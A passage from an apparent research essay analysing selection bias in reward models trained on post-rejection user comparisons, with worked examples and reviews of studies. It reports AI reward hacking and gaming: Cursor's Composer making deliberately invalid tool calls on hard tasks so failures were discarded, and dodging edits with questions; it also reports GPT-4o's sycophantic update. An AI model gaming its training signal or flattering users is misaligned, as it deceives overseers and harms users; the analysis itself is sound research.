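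A developer also cannot know in advance which way the remaining error goes. Its direction under the Gumbel distribution, which leads exactly to the Bradley-Terry model, differs from its direction under the normal distribution. With independent Gumbel tastes, the higher of a user's two utilities has the same distribution whichever response it belongs to. After a rejection, the first response can win only if the user values both responses below the threshold. Its recorded win rate is therefore its true win rate multiplied by the rate at which users would reject the second response.

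Suppose again that 76% of users prefer A and that they reject B half the time. With Gumbel tastes, the pooled log-odds gap is 1.86, and adding a position term reduces it to 1.56, still well above the true 1.15. With normal tastes, the position term led to an underestimate. The choice of distribution hardly matters for ordinary comparisons, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the fitted models are usually very similar. It matters after a rejection because the sample then comes from one end of the distribution, where the Gumbel and normal differ more.

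A position term also picks up ordinary order effects, which occur without any rejection. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human annotators preferred the second response to the first by 5.1 percentage points. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and AI judges across several languages, repeated 10% of the comparisons with the order reversed, and people gave consistent answers more than 90% of the time. These effects are small next to the second response's 80-point lead in the benchmark at a 20% rejection rate (90% against 10%). If regenerated responses from the same model win by a similar margin, reading order is unlikely to be the main reason.

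*HelpSteer2-Preference* offers two explanations for its 5.1 points. Annotators may have been influenced by what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Data from a product that uses one model for first responses and another for regenerations cannot distinguish between these explanations, because position and model coincide in every comparison. Any value of h fits such data equally well once the models' rewards are adjusted to it.

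### When rejecting a response changes the judgment

So far, we have assumed that rejecting a response doesn't change users' opinions of the two responses they then compare, but it might. Economists face a similar question when they study why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman distinguishes two explanations. In true state dependence, the experience itself changes what happens later, while in spurious state dependence, it only reveals a lasting difference that already existed between people. A user's persistent taste for paragraphs over lists produces spurious dependence, and frustration caused by a bad answer produces true dependence.

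A user who has just pressed "regenerate" may favor the second response because they are annoyed with the first and judge it more harshly, or because they expect a retry to be better and see an improvement that isn't there. But a user who expected a large improvement and got a small one could be less likely to choose the second response. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare language models, warns that slow responses may lose favor regardless of their content. A user who has had to wait for a second attempt might hold the delay against it.

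*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a formula for estimating how much such effects could matter. It models the recorded preference rate as p₀ + fδ, where p₀ is the usual rate, f is the share of comparisons made by people in an altered state, and δ is how far that state shifts their preferences. In one illustrative example, 20% of raters are affected and their preferences shift by 15 percentage points. The recorded rate then moves by 3 points, and the fitted reward difference between two evenly matched responses is off by about 0.12. The paper is about paid annotators working under stress, and it presents no direct evidence that stress has changed their preference labels.

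In post-rejection data, everyone who makes a comparison has just rejected a response, so f could be as high as 1. The same 15-point shift would then apply in full, making the reward difference wrong by 0.62. This error is serious but much smaller than the 2.2 that selection alone produces in the benchmark with a 20% rejection rate. If a large part of users' tastes persists, selection is probably the bigger problem.

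A position term, h, can correct for a change in judgment more easily than for selection. If rejecting the first response shifts the log-odds of preferring the second by the same amount in every pair, h absorbs the shift completely and the estimated reward differences are correct. But a poor first answer may annoy users more than a mediocre one, and then the shift varies from pair to pair.

Many corrections for selection use dissatisfied users' comparisons to estimate what satisfied users would have preferred. If rejecting a response changes how users make those comparisons, even a correction that handles the selection perfectly will include that change in its estimates for satisfied users. It would then estimate how all users would choose if they were annoyed with the first response, although most were content with it.

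## What does a reward model learn wrongly from these comparisons?

If users' tastes persist, a reward model trained on post-rejection comparisons learns how rarely users reject a response, not how many prefer it. The two measures often give the same ranking, because people tend to reject bad responses. But the reward model may rank two responses in the wrong order when most users like one of them and a few strongly dislike it.

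### From preferences to rejection rates

Suppose one model writes responses A and B equally often, and each user's tastes last from the rejection to the comparison. Let q_A and q_B be the shares of users who would reject A and B. If rejections are rare, hardly anyone would reject both, so a user who rejects B almost always finds A acceptable and picks it. A therefore collects about one win for every rejection of B, and B about one for every rejection of A:

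recorded odds that A beats B ≈ q_B / q_A.

The exact odds also depend on the share of users who would reject both responses, q_AB, and on the fraction of those users who prefer A, written a:

recorded odds = (q_B + (2a − 1) q_AB) / (q_A − (2a − 1) q_AB).

The approximation is good when q_AB is much smaller than q_A and q_B. It fails if the same people reject everything, because their comparisons reflect their real preferences between A and B. In the earlier example with normally distributed tastes, lowering the acceptance threshold from 0 to −2 raises A's recorded win rate from 79% to 94%, although 76% of users prefer A at both thresholds.

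The log of these odds is the reward gap, so each response's reward is −log(its rejection rate), plus a constant. Halving the rejection rate adds 0.69 to the reward, whether the rate falls from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

A theorem in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends this to any number of responses. If the winner and loser of each comparison are independent draws for a given prompt, the data follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reward of a response is the log of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. When rejections are rare, nearly all the losers are first responses that users rejected, and nearly all the winners are ordinary second responses. How often the model writes a response affects both frequencies equally, so it cancels out and the reward depends only on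 the response's rejection rate.

Because such data fit the Bradley-Terry model, a developer who tests the reward model on more comparisons from the same log will find nothing wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that neural networks can tolerate a lot of random label error, but that standard training does not remove systematic error.

Rejection rates also depend on whether users who dislike a response act on it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats feedback such as copying an answer as the product of whether the user likes the answer and whether the user acts on it. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. Similarly, suppose 20% of users dislike each of two responses. Half of those who dislike the first press "regenerate", but only a tenth of those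 who dislike the second do, perhaps because its flaw is less annoying. The rejection rates are then 10% and 2%, and the reward model scores the second response 1.6 higher even though equally many users dislike each. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that score equally good responses differently as oversensitive, and argues that these differences harm training.

### A popular response that never wins

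Suppose users ask whether a business plan is any good. Response D, a frank critique, has a utility of 2 for 90% of users and −2 for the other 10%. Response C, which is polite and noncommittal, has a utility of 0.5 for everyone. Users reject any response with a utility below 0.

| | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Users who prefer it | 10% | 90% |
| Rejection rate | 0% | 10% |
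| Share of recorded wins | 100% | 0% |

Everyone accepts C when it comes first, so the log records no comparison. When D comes first, only the 10% of users who dislike it reject it, and all of them prefer C. Every recorded comparison therefore favors C, although nine in ten users prefer D. Because C always wins, a larger reward gap always fits the data better, and training keeps widening the gap until something else, such as a penalty on large rewards, stops it.

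The ranking stays reversed even if some rejections are accidental. If 1% of users who are content with a response press "regenerate" anyway, D wins a few comparisons, but C still wins 85%. D takes the lead only if that rate exceeds about 6%. A position term can't correct the ranking if there are no accidental rejections, because C is then the second response in every comparison.

This kind of reversal happens only if the more popular response also has the higher rejection rate. That can occur when users disagree strongly about one response and are mildly content with the other. Jokes, blunt criticism, firm opinions and unusual formats are likely to divide users in this way. If tastes persist, the theory predicts that a reward model trained on these comparisons will favor inoffensive answers that nobody has reason to reject, even if few people would choose them. The ranking can matter even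 when the reward gap is small. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that maximizing reward without a KL penalty leaves only the top-scoring response, even if 49% of people prefer the other one.

### Refusals

When a model refuses a request, only users who object to the refusal compare it with a second response. Suppose users reject 40% of refusals and 5% of answers that comply, and hardly anyone would reject both. The reward model then scores complying about log(40/5), or 2.1, higher than refusing, regardless of which response the 60% who accepted the refusal would have preferred.

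Collecting comparisons only after users reject a response can exaggerate how much users dislike refusals. But even an exact measure of users' preferences would not show whether a refusal was right, because the refusal may prevent harm to someone else.

People dislike refusals even when they haven't been selected for being dissatisfied. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time, against 36% for other responses. These voters had not rejected a response beforehand, so part of the low reward for refusals would exist even without selection bias.

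The clearest evidence that user feedback can teach a reward model to score justified refusals too low comes from *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). They trained reward models on about 186,000 responses from WildChat, using users' next messages to judge satisfaction, and found that users often complained even when the chatbot was right to refuse. They used a language model to identify about 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the labels, and corrected those labels. A reward model trained without the corrections was 28.5% accurate on test prompts where the chatbot should refuse, compared with 90.4% for one trained with them. On prompts where the chatbot should help, the uncorrected version was more accurate, at 97.0% compared with 72.0%.

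These labels came from typed messages and included both praise and complaints, so applying the result to post-rejection comparisons is an inference. Those comparisons would probably be more one-sided because they leave out users who accepted the refusal.

Refusals account for few complaints overall. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sampled responses from the WildChat and LMSYS conversation datasets. Fewer than 3% were refusals, and refusals were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' result that a tiny share of labels had a large effect on one kind of prompt.

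Many users who get a refusal never ask for another response. Kireyev compared conversations in which the same model refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and data source that allowed a precise estimate, refusing made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots to write stories, users sent the same text again in 17% of prompts that followed a refusal on a sensitive topic, compared with 8% after other responses. The people who retry may be those who most want the request fulfilled. If so, their comparisons overstate how much other users object to the refusal, even those who were also dissatisfied.

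### Which pairs the data contain

Rejection also determines which pairs of responses the reward model learns from. If a model writes all responses equally often, the number of comparisons for each pair is proportional to the sum of the two responses' rejection rates. A developer who wants 1,000 comparisons between two responses that users each reject 1% of the time needs 100,000 turns with that pair, even if every user answers the question.

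Selection bias matters most when no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can fit all the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest fit on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Suppose 60% of users prefer E to F, 80% prefer E to G, and 85% prefer F to G. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the last two figures imply that F is better than E, which contradicts the first. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted model predicts that E beats F 56% of the time. Now suppose users reject G 40% of the time and the other two 1% of the time. The data then contain about 20 times as many comparisons of E or F with G as of E with F, and even though every label is sound, the fitted model now predicts that F beats E 56% of the time.

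Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that wrote the responses. They propose a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner directly, so it doesn't have to fit all pairs with a single score per response. This could solve the problem with E, F and G, but not the one with C and D, where the data includes the right pair but the wrong people judge it.

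The choice of pairs can do more harm when users disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the case where each user follows a different Bradley-Terry model but developers fit a single one to everyone. The loss in average utility from RLHF or DPO then depends on how the pairs are sampled, and in the worst case it has no upper limit if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. Post-rejection pairs have this dependence even if the model writes both responses independently, because at least one of them was rejected, so learning that one is good makes it more likely that the other is bad. The worst case may be far from what happens in practice, but developers have no general guarantee that the loss will be limited.

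A reward model's accuracy matters most on the best responses. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how different reward errors affect a policy that maximizes reward under a KL penalty. If the reward model ranks the best 10% of responses correctly and misgrades the rest, the policy still performs close to the optimum once it has moved moderately far from the reference policy. If the reward model misranks the best responses, performance collapses as the policy moves further. Post-rejection data cover the best responses least well, and models rarely write them to begin with.

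These errors may be hard to notice in overall accuracy. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which most comparisons involve the same two responses. The reward model can score both correctly and misjudge only a third response that is rarely compared.

### When a hidden aim shapes both prompts and preferences

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a related problem, in which a user's unrecorded aim affects both what they ask and which response they prefer. They used an extended version of HH-RLHF, a public data set with some comparisons judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The extended version adds synthetic labels so that every pair is judged for both aims. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, varying how often the type of prompt matched the labeler's aim from 50% (no link) to 100%.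 They then measured accuracy on matched and mismatched examples, such as a prompt from the harmlessness set judged for helpfulness.

One study compared a standard reward model, which received the labeler's aim as an extra input, with two alternatives. The more successful alternative had separate outputs for the two aims and an adversarial network trained to predict the aim from the reward model's internal representation of the text. Training penalized representations that made the aim easy to predict, so that the reward model would rely less on the type of prompt.

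| Training examples where prompt and aim match | Standard: matched test | Standard: mismatched test | Adversarial: matched test | Adversarial: mismatched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on matched examples and fell on mismatched ones. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have thought the reward model was improving. When 10% of the training examples were mismatched, the adversarial method recovered about half of the accuracy lost between the 50% and 100% conditions, but when none were, it did no better than the standard model.

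Post-rejection data resemble the 100% condition because satisfied users provide no comparisons. The experiment also gave its models each user's aim, an advantage that a product would lack.

In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how closely truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated in the training data. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered accuracy only from 69.3% to 67.6% on similar data, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on data where the two qualities tended to conflict. A reward model could have the same problem if the responses that users reject tend to have several flaws at once, because it would struggle to learn which flaw matters.

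The researchers conclude that better model designs are not enough, and that developers should change how they collect data. They recommend randomly assigning prompts and responses to a representative group of people, asking them to explain their choices, and generating pairs that differ in only one feature.

### When rejected responses are useful hard cases

A developer could argue that the selection is an advantage, because rejections show where a model fails and comparing two responses that everyone finds acceptable may teach it little. If users judge both responses afresh and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the uneven mix of pairs does no harm, and concentrating on failures could save effort.

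Rejections can be even more useful when a response contains an error that any user would object to after noticing it. If a chatbot writes code that fails on some inputs, the users who reject it are likely to include those who found the bug. Their comparisons may be a better guide to quality than those of users who never ran the code. A developer who wants correct code might reasonably prefer these judgments, even though they would differ from the target preference rate.

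Peng and colleagues provide some support for learning from complaints. Their larger model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can ignore superficial features such as style and length. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that users often complain about long but incorrect answers. However, their training data also included signs of satisfaction, so the result does not show that complaints alone are enough.

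Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether prompts that draw complaints are better training material. They had a stronger model answer 20,000 such prompts and 20,000 random ones, then trained two smaller models on the answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on the complaint prompts gave better results for one model and worse results for the other. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, the random prompts gave better results in all four comparisons, though mostly by small margins. When the stronger model also took the complaints into account, models trained on its answers beat those trained on the random prompts in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench but lost by wider margins on WildBench. The experiment did not use preferences between responses, so it tests only whether the prompts are informative.

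The hard-cases argument therefore works best for flaws that users would agree on, such as broken code or a wrong calculation. It is weaker for tone, length and format, because users who reject a response may have different tastes from those who accept it. Developers rely most on human comparisons to judge these three qualities.

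## What happens to a model trained on them over several rounds?

When a developer trains a model on post-rejection comparisons, deploys it and repeats the process, users' rejections of the new model's responses supply the next round of data. Training removes the obvious faults first, so later rejections are fewer and depend more on individual taste. Training also favors responses that users never reject, even if they would prefer something else. Those responses produce no comparisons, so the new data can't correct the mistake. Several research teams have trained models on dissatisfied users' conversations and report better benchmark scores, but none repeated the whole cycle with real users. In the closest real case, a coding model from the company Cursor began to produce output that kept its failures out of the training data.

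### Fewer rejections, and more of them due to taste

Suppose users reject 12% of a model's first responses for faults that anyone would object to, such as code that doesn't run, and another 8% only because the response doesn't suit their taste. If each round of training removes three quarters of the faults but doesn't reduce the rejections over taste, the rejection rate falls from 20% to 11% and then to 8.75%. The share of comparisons that come from rejections over taste rises from 40% to 73% and then to 91%. Real training would probably reduce these rejections a little too, but a model without information about the user can't suit everyone. Sharma and colleagues suspected a similar shift in users' ratings of Claude.

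Each comparison also becomes less informative. If tastes persist and the two responses are equally good, the second response wins 90% of comparisons at a rejection rate of 20% and 97.5% at a rate of 5%. Entropy measures how much a label adds to what an analyst could already guess. A label with even odds carries 1 bit, one with 90:10 odds carries 0.47 bits, and one with 97.5:2.5 odds carries 0.17. So 100,000 turns yield about 9,400 bits at the higher rejection rate and 840 at the lower one, an elevenfold drop in information from a fourfold drop in comparisons.

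If users judge both responses afresh, the comparisons still get scarcer with each round, but they remain accurate.

### How a wrong ranking compounds

With rare rejections and persistent tastes, the reward model scores a response at −log q plus a constant, where q is its rejection rate. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref × exp(r / β), so one round of training multiplies each response's probability by q^(−1/β), before rescaling. If the newly trained model becomes the reference for the next round, then after n rounds

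π_n(y | x) is proportional to π_0(y | x) × q(x, y)^(−n/β).

The response with the lowest rejection rate eventually takes over, however many users would prefer another one.

In a variant of the business plan example, a frank critique still has a utility of 2 for 90% of users and −2 for the rest, but the noncommittal answer now has a utility of 0.5 for 98% of users and −1 for the other 2%, all of whom like the critique. Nine in ten users prefer the critique. But users reject it 10% of the time and the noncommittal answer only 2% of the time, so the noncommittal answer wins five out of six comparisons between them. With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds that the model writes the noncommittal answer by 5. The table shows the results for a model that starts by writing each answer half the time.

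| Rounds of training | Share of noncommittal answers | Rejection rate | Average utility | Comparisons between the two answers, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0% | 1.04 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 83% | 3.3% | 0.66 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 96% | 2.3% | 0.51 | 444 |
| 3 | 99% | 2.1% | 0.48 | 94 |

A developer who tracked the rejection rate would see it fall by two thirds and might conclude that users were happier, although average utility has more than halved. After three rounds the log still contains about 2,000 rejections per 100,000 turns, but nearly all of them lead to a comparison between two noncommittal answers. A developer who discovered the mistake at that point would have little data to fix it with.

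If the developer keeps the original model as the reference policy for the KL penalty in every round and fits the reward model to the latest comparisons, the noncommittal share stays at 83%, because the reward gap is log 5 each time. The ranking is still wrong, but the error no longer grows from round to round.

### Cursor's coding model

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent called Composer, which edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on its users' behavior. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and updates the model. It then tests the new version for regressions and deploys it. One cycle takes about five hours, so the data come almost entirely from the version being trained. Jackson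 and colleagues say the rewards are noisy even with such recent data, and that data from older versions would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor's model Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a terminal command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail at, because the discarded examples never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

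Hypothetical rewards show why the behavior appeared on difficult tasks in particular. If a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns −1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average on a task where Composer succeeds 80% of the time, and −0.6 on a task where it succeeds 20% of the time. An example with a broken call is discarded and contributes nothing to training, which amounts to a reward of 0. A broken call is therefore worse than an honest attempt on the easy task but better than one on the hard task. Training makes failed attempts less likely, and broken calls become more likely because no example discourages them.

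In the earlier mortgage example, users decide which turns enter the data. At Cursor, the model's output determined which examples were recorded, and training could change that output. If S is 1 for a recorded example and 0 for a discarded one, training maximized the average of S × reward instead of the average reward. When the expected reward is negative, an action that gets the example discarded improves that average. This selection effect on the policy is harder to correct than a biased sample because each new version of the model changes which examples are missing.

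Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from its edits, and Cursor didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. But the reward function never made asking more questions a worse choice than editing, and Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen sharply without intervention. They noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward function to stabilize that rate. They don't give the new formula. Questions are harder to judge than broken calls, which are always failures. To tell whether a question was better than an edit, Cursor would have to know how the user would have reacted to the edit.

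In A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users, Cursor's training improved Composer 1.5. Its edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and it responded 10.3% faster. The first two figures are encouraging but hard to interpret alone. If Cursor measured the first as a share of the edits Composer made, avoiding risky edits would also raise it.

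Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulated tasks, because people who need working code won't tolerate tricks. That is plausible as long as users' objections reach the developer. Broken tool calls persisted because Cursor was discarding the evidence of them. A chatbot trained on post-rejection comparisons could similarly drift toward wrong answers that look right, because users don't reject errors they fail to notice.

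Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, avoids this problem by assigning an explicit reward to showing nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which was Cursor's goal. The standard loss for comparisons has no equivalent of Tab's zero reward, because it ignores accepted turns.

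Penalizing broken calls works less well on long tasks because one error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward, as Cursor notes in its account of Composer 2.5, a later model. Cursor therefore added a hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model toward the probabilities it produced with the hint in its context.

### What training on dissatisfied users has achieved

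Research on user complaints has mostly used public chat logs and standard benchmarks, in which a language model grades answers to a fixed set of questions. A higher score means the answers improved by that model's standards. To detect selection bias, researchers would also need judgments from users who accepted the original responses, or at least a comparison with a model trained on conversation turns chosen some other way.

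Shi and colleagues trained three small open models on WildFeedback, their data set of response pairs in which the response that drew a complaint is usually the rejected one. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, which takes its prompts from instruction data sets and uses GPT-4 to pick the preferred responses. The table gives win rates in percent for the versions in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length because graders tend to favor long answers.

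| Model | AlpacaEval 2: original | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback | Arena-Hard: original | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 | 15.4 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 20.6 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 | 24.9 | 27.6 | 27.9 |

UltraFeedback, which contains no user complaints, produced most of the same gains. WildFeedback had a clearer advantage when Qwen 2 wrote both responses, with scores of 42.6 against 38.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.1 against 29.2 on Arena-Hard. But the two data sets differ in more than the source of the feedback. For example, WildFeedback's prompts are about six times as long.

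Shi and colleagues also built a test from 540 prompts in conversations kept out of training. LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback on 45.5% of them and lost on 38.8%, and its win rate rose to 50.8% when the grader saw a summary of what the user wanted. The researchers tried to represent majority preferences by clustering the prompts and keeping those with the most typical preferences, but every prompt came from a conversation in which the user had expressed dissatisfaction. The test therefore reflects what is typical among users who complain, and a model could do better on it while getting worse for everyone else. The researchers acknowledge that their data may underrepresent satisfied users.

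DRIFT is the closest of these projects to a study of repeated rounds. It pairs old responses that drew complaints with new ones from the model in training. Wang and colleagues compared it with two other methods, SPIN and IterDPO, on two sizes of Qwen2.5. SPIN treats responses that satisfied users as winners and the model's own as losers. In IterDPO, the model writes both responses and sees the complaint only when writing the winner. All three methods started from a model trained on the 491 cases in which a revision satisfied the user. The table below shows the scores after two rounds, with about 4,000 examples per method except in the last row.

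| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, 7B | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| 491 starting pairs only | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.7 | 40.3 |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 | 20.6 | 18.6 |
| IterDPO | 48.9 | 56.6 | 41.2 | 48.3 |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 57.6 | 43.8 | 46.8 |
| DRIFT, about 11,000 examples | 51.7 | 58.3 | 46.6 | 45.3 |

DRIFT did best on WildBench, but its advantage on AlpacaEval 2 is less clear. More than half of the 7B model's gain on AlpacaEval 2 came from the 491 starting pairs. With scores adjusted for length, the final 7B model scored 42.7, compared with 42.1 after training on those pairs alone. The larger model's length-adjusted score fell slightly, from 45.8 at its starting point to 44.9.

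When Wang and colleagues extended the 7B run to five rounds, DRIFT's WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth and fell to 51.2 in the fifth, while SPIN and IterDPO declined after the first. The DRIFT model also kept producing a wider variety of high-scoring answers than models trained with the other methods. These results are reassuring about repeated training but provide little evidence about repeated deployment, because the losing responses came from the same ChatGPT logs in every round and no user saw or rejected an answer from the new models.

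It is also unclear whether the gains came from users' dissatisfaction. DRIFT did about as well on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores had identified the losing responses, and the results changed little when the model wrote its winners without seeing the complaint. Perhaps Qwen2.5's answers were better than the older ones in the logs. That would also explain SPIN's decline, since SPIN trained the model to imitate old ChatGPT answers that users had liked. Running DRIFT with accepted ChatGPT responses as the losers would test this. If scores rose just as much, the complaints would have added nothing.

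The experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier made this kind of comparison, between complaint prompts and random ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to imitate. The researchers also tried KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples, on the original responses that users had praised or criticized. These are the results for prompts from WildChat.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
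|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to complaint prompts | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

This design could detect whether selecting prompts by complaint hurts performance, and on WildBench it did, though only slightly for Vicuna. Users' tastes could affect the new answers only in the last row, where GPT-4o-mini read the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that row's WildBench scores are low because training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. A bias toward the particular wishes of people who complain would produce similar scores, and a language model's grades on benchmark answers can't be used to distinguish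 the two explanations.

The same experiments cast doubt on the assumption that a second response is better than the first. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare the original chatbots' responses from before and after the user's complaint, with the complaint included in the model's input. The model rated the later response higher in only 58% of cases from LMSYS, where most of the chatbots were weak, and in 74% from WildChat. A data set that always labels the second response as better could therefore contain many wrong labels.

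Some methods use every follow-up message, including friendly ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely each token of a response would have been if the model had seen the user's next message. Training then raises the probability of tokens that the message makes more likely and lowers the probability of the others. After training on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts.

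This method removes the bias toward complaints but still needs the user to reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out about 6,000 conversations that ended after one response. Some of the users in those conversations may have been satisfied, and others may have given up. If a company ran the method continuously, it would not correct responses that ended the conversation, much as Composer's broken tool calls went uncorrected.

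### When users' approval enters the reward

Products that reward approval create the opposite incentive, because a model gains by getting users to leave a record. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, added thumbs ratings to the reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and several changes went out at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

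OpenAI's sycophantic update shows how easily ordinary tests can miss such a change. The company's benchmarks looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

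Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, provide firmer evidence about approval. At Meta, they trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart to a response, which users did on about 0.1% of messages. They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with different weights on that reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher weight by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and too much weight on hearts led the model to add needless farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often gave hearts when ending a conversation.

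At a base rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The other users' opinion of the new style is unknown. The reward model predicted changes in the rate of hearts very well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, but that is not evidence about users who never give hearts. A developer who used the rejection rate to check a model trained on rejections would have the same problem, since the rate can fall while users become less satisfied.

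Positive ratings and post-rejection comparisons would probably favor different styles. An effusive answer that delights some users and irritates others can earn many hearts or thumbs-up ratings, but it would do badly in post-rejection comparisons, where only the irritated users count. Agreeing with the user may do well in both, because people like it and seldom reject it, so collecting only rejections does not protect against sycophancy.

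OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI would then depend less on who presses a button after a particular response, but Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model.

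## Can the recorded comparisons be reweighted to stand for the missing ones?

Reweighting can correct for topics or groups of users that supply too many comparisons, provided that the log records every factor linking a user's rejection to their preference and that every kind of turn has some chance of yielding a comparison. Post-rejection data often fail both conditions. If a persistent taste drives the rejections, weights based on even accurate rejection rates can increase the error. If users never reject responses in some kinds of turns, there are no comparisons from those turns to reweight.

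### How inverse propensity weighting works

The propensity of a turn is the probability that it yields a recorded comparison, given the information logged about it. If turns of a certain kind yield a comparison one time in twenty, each recorded comparison stands for twenty turns, so the analyst gives it a weight of 20. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting.

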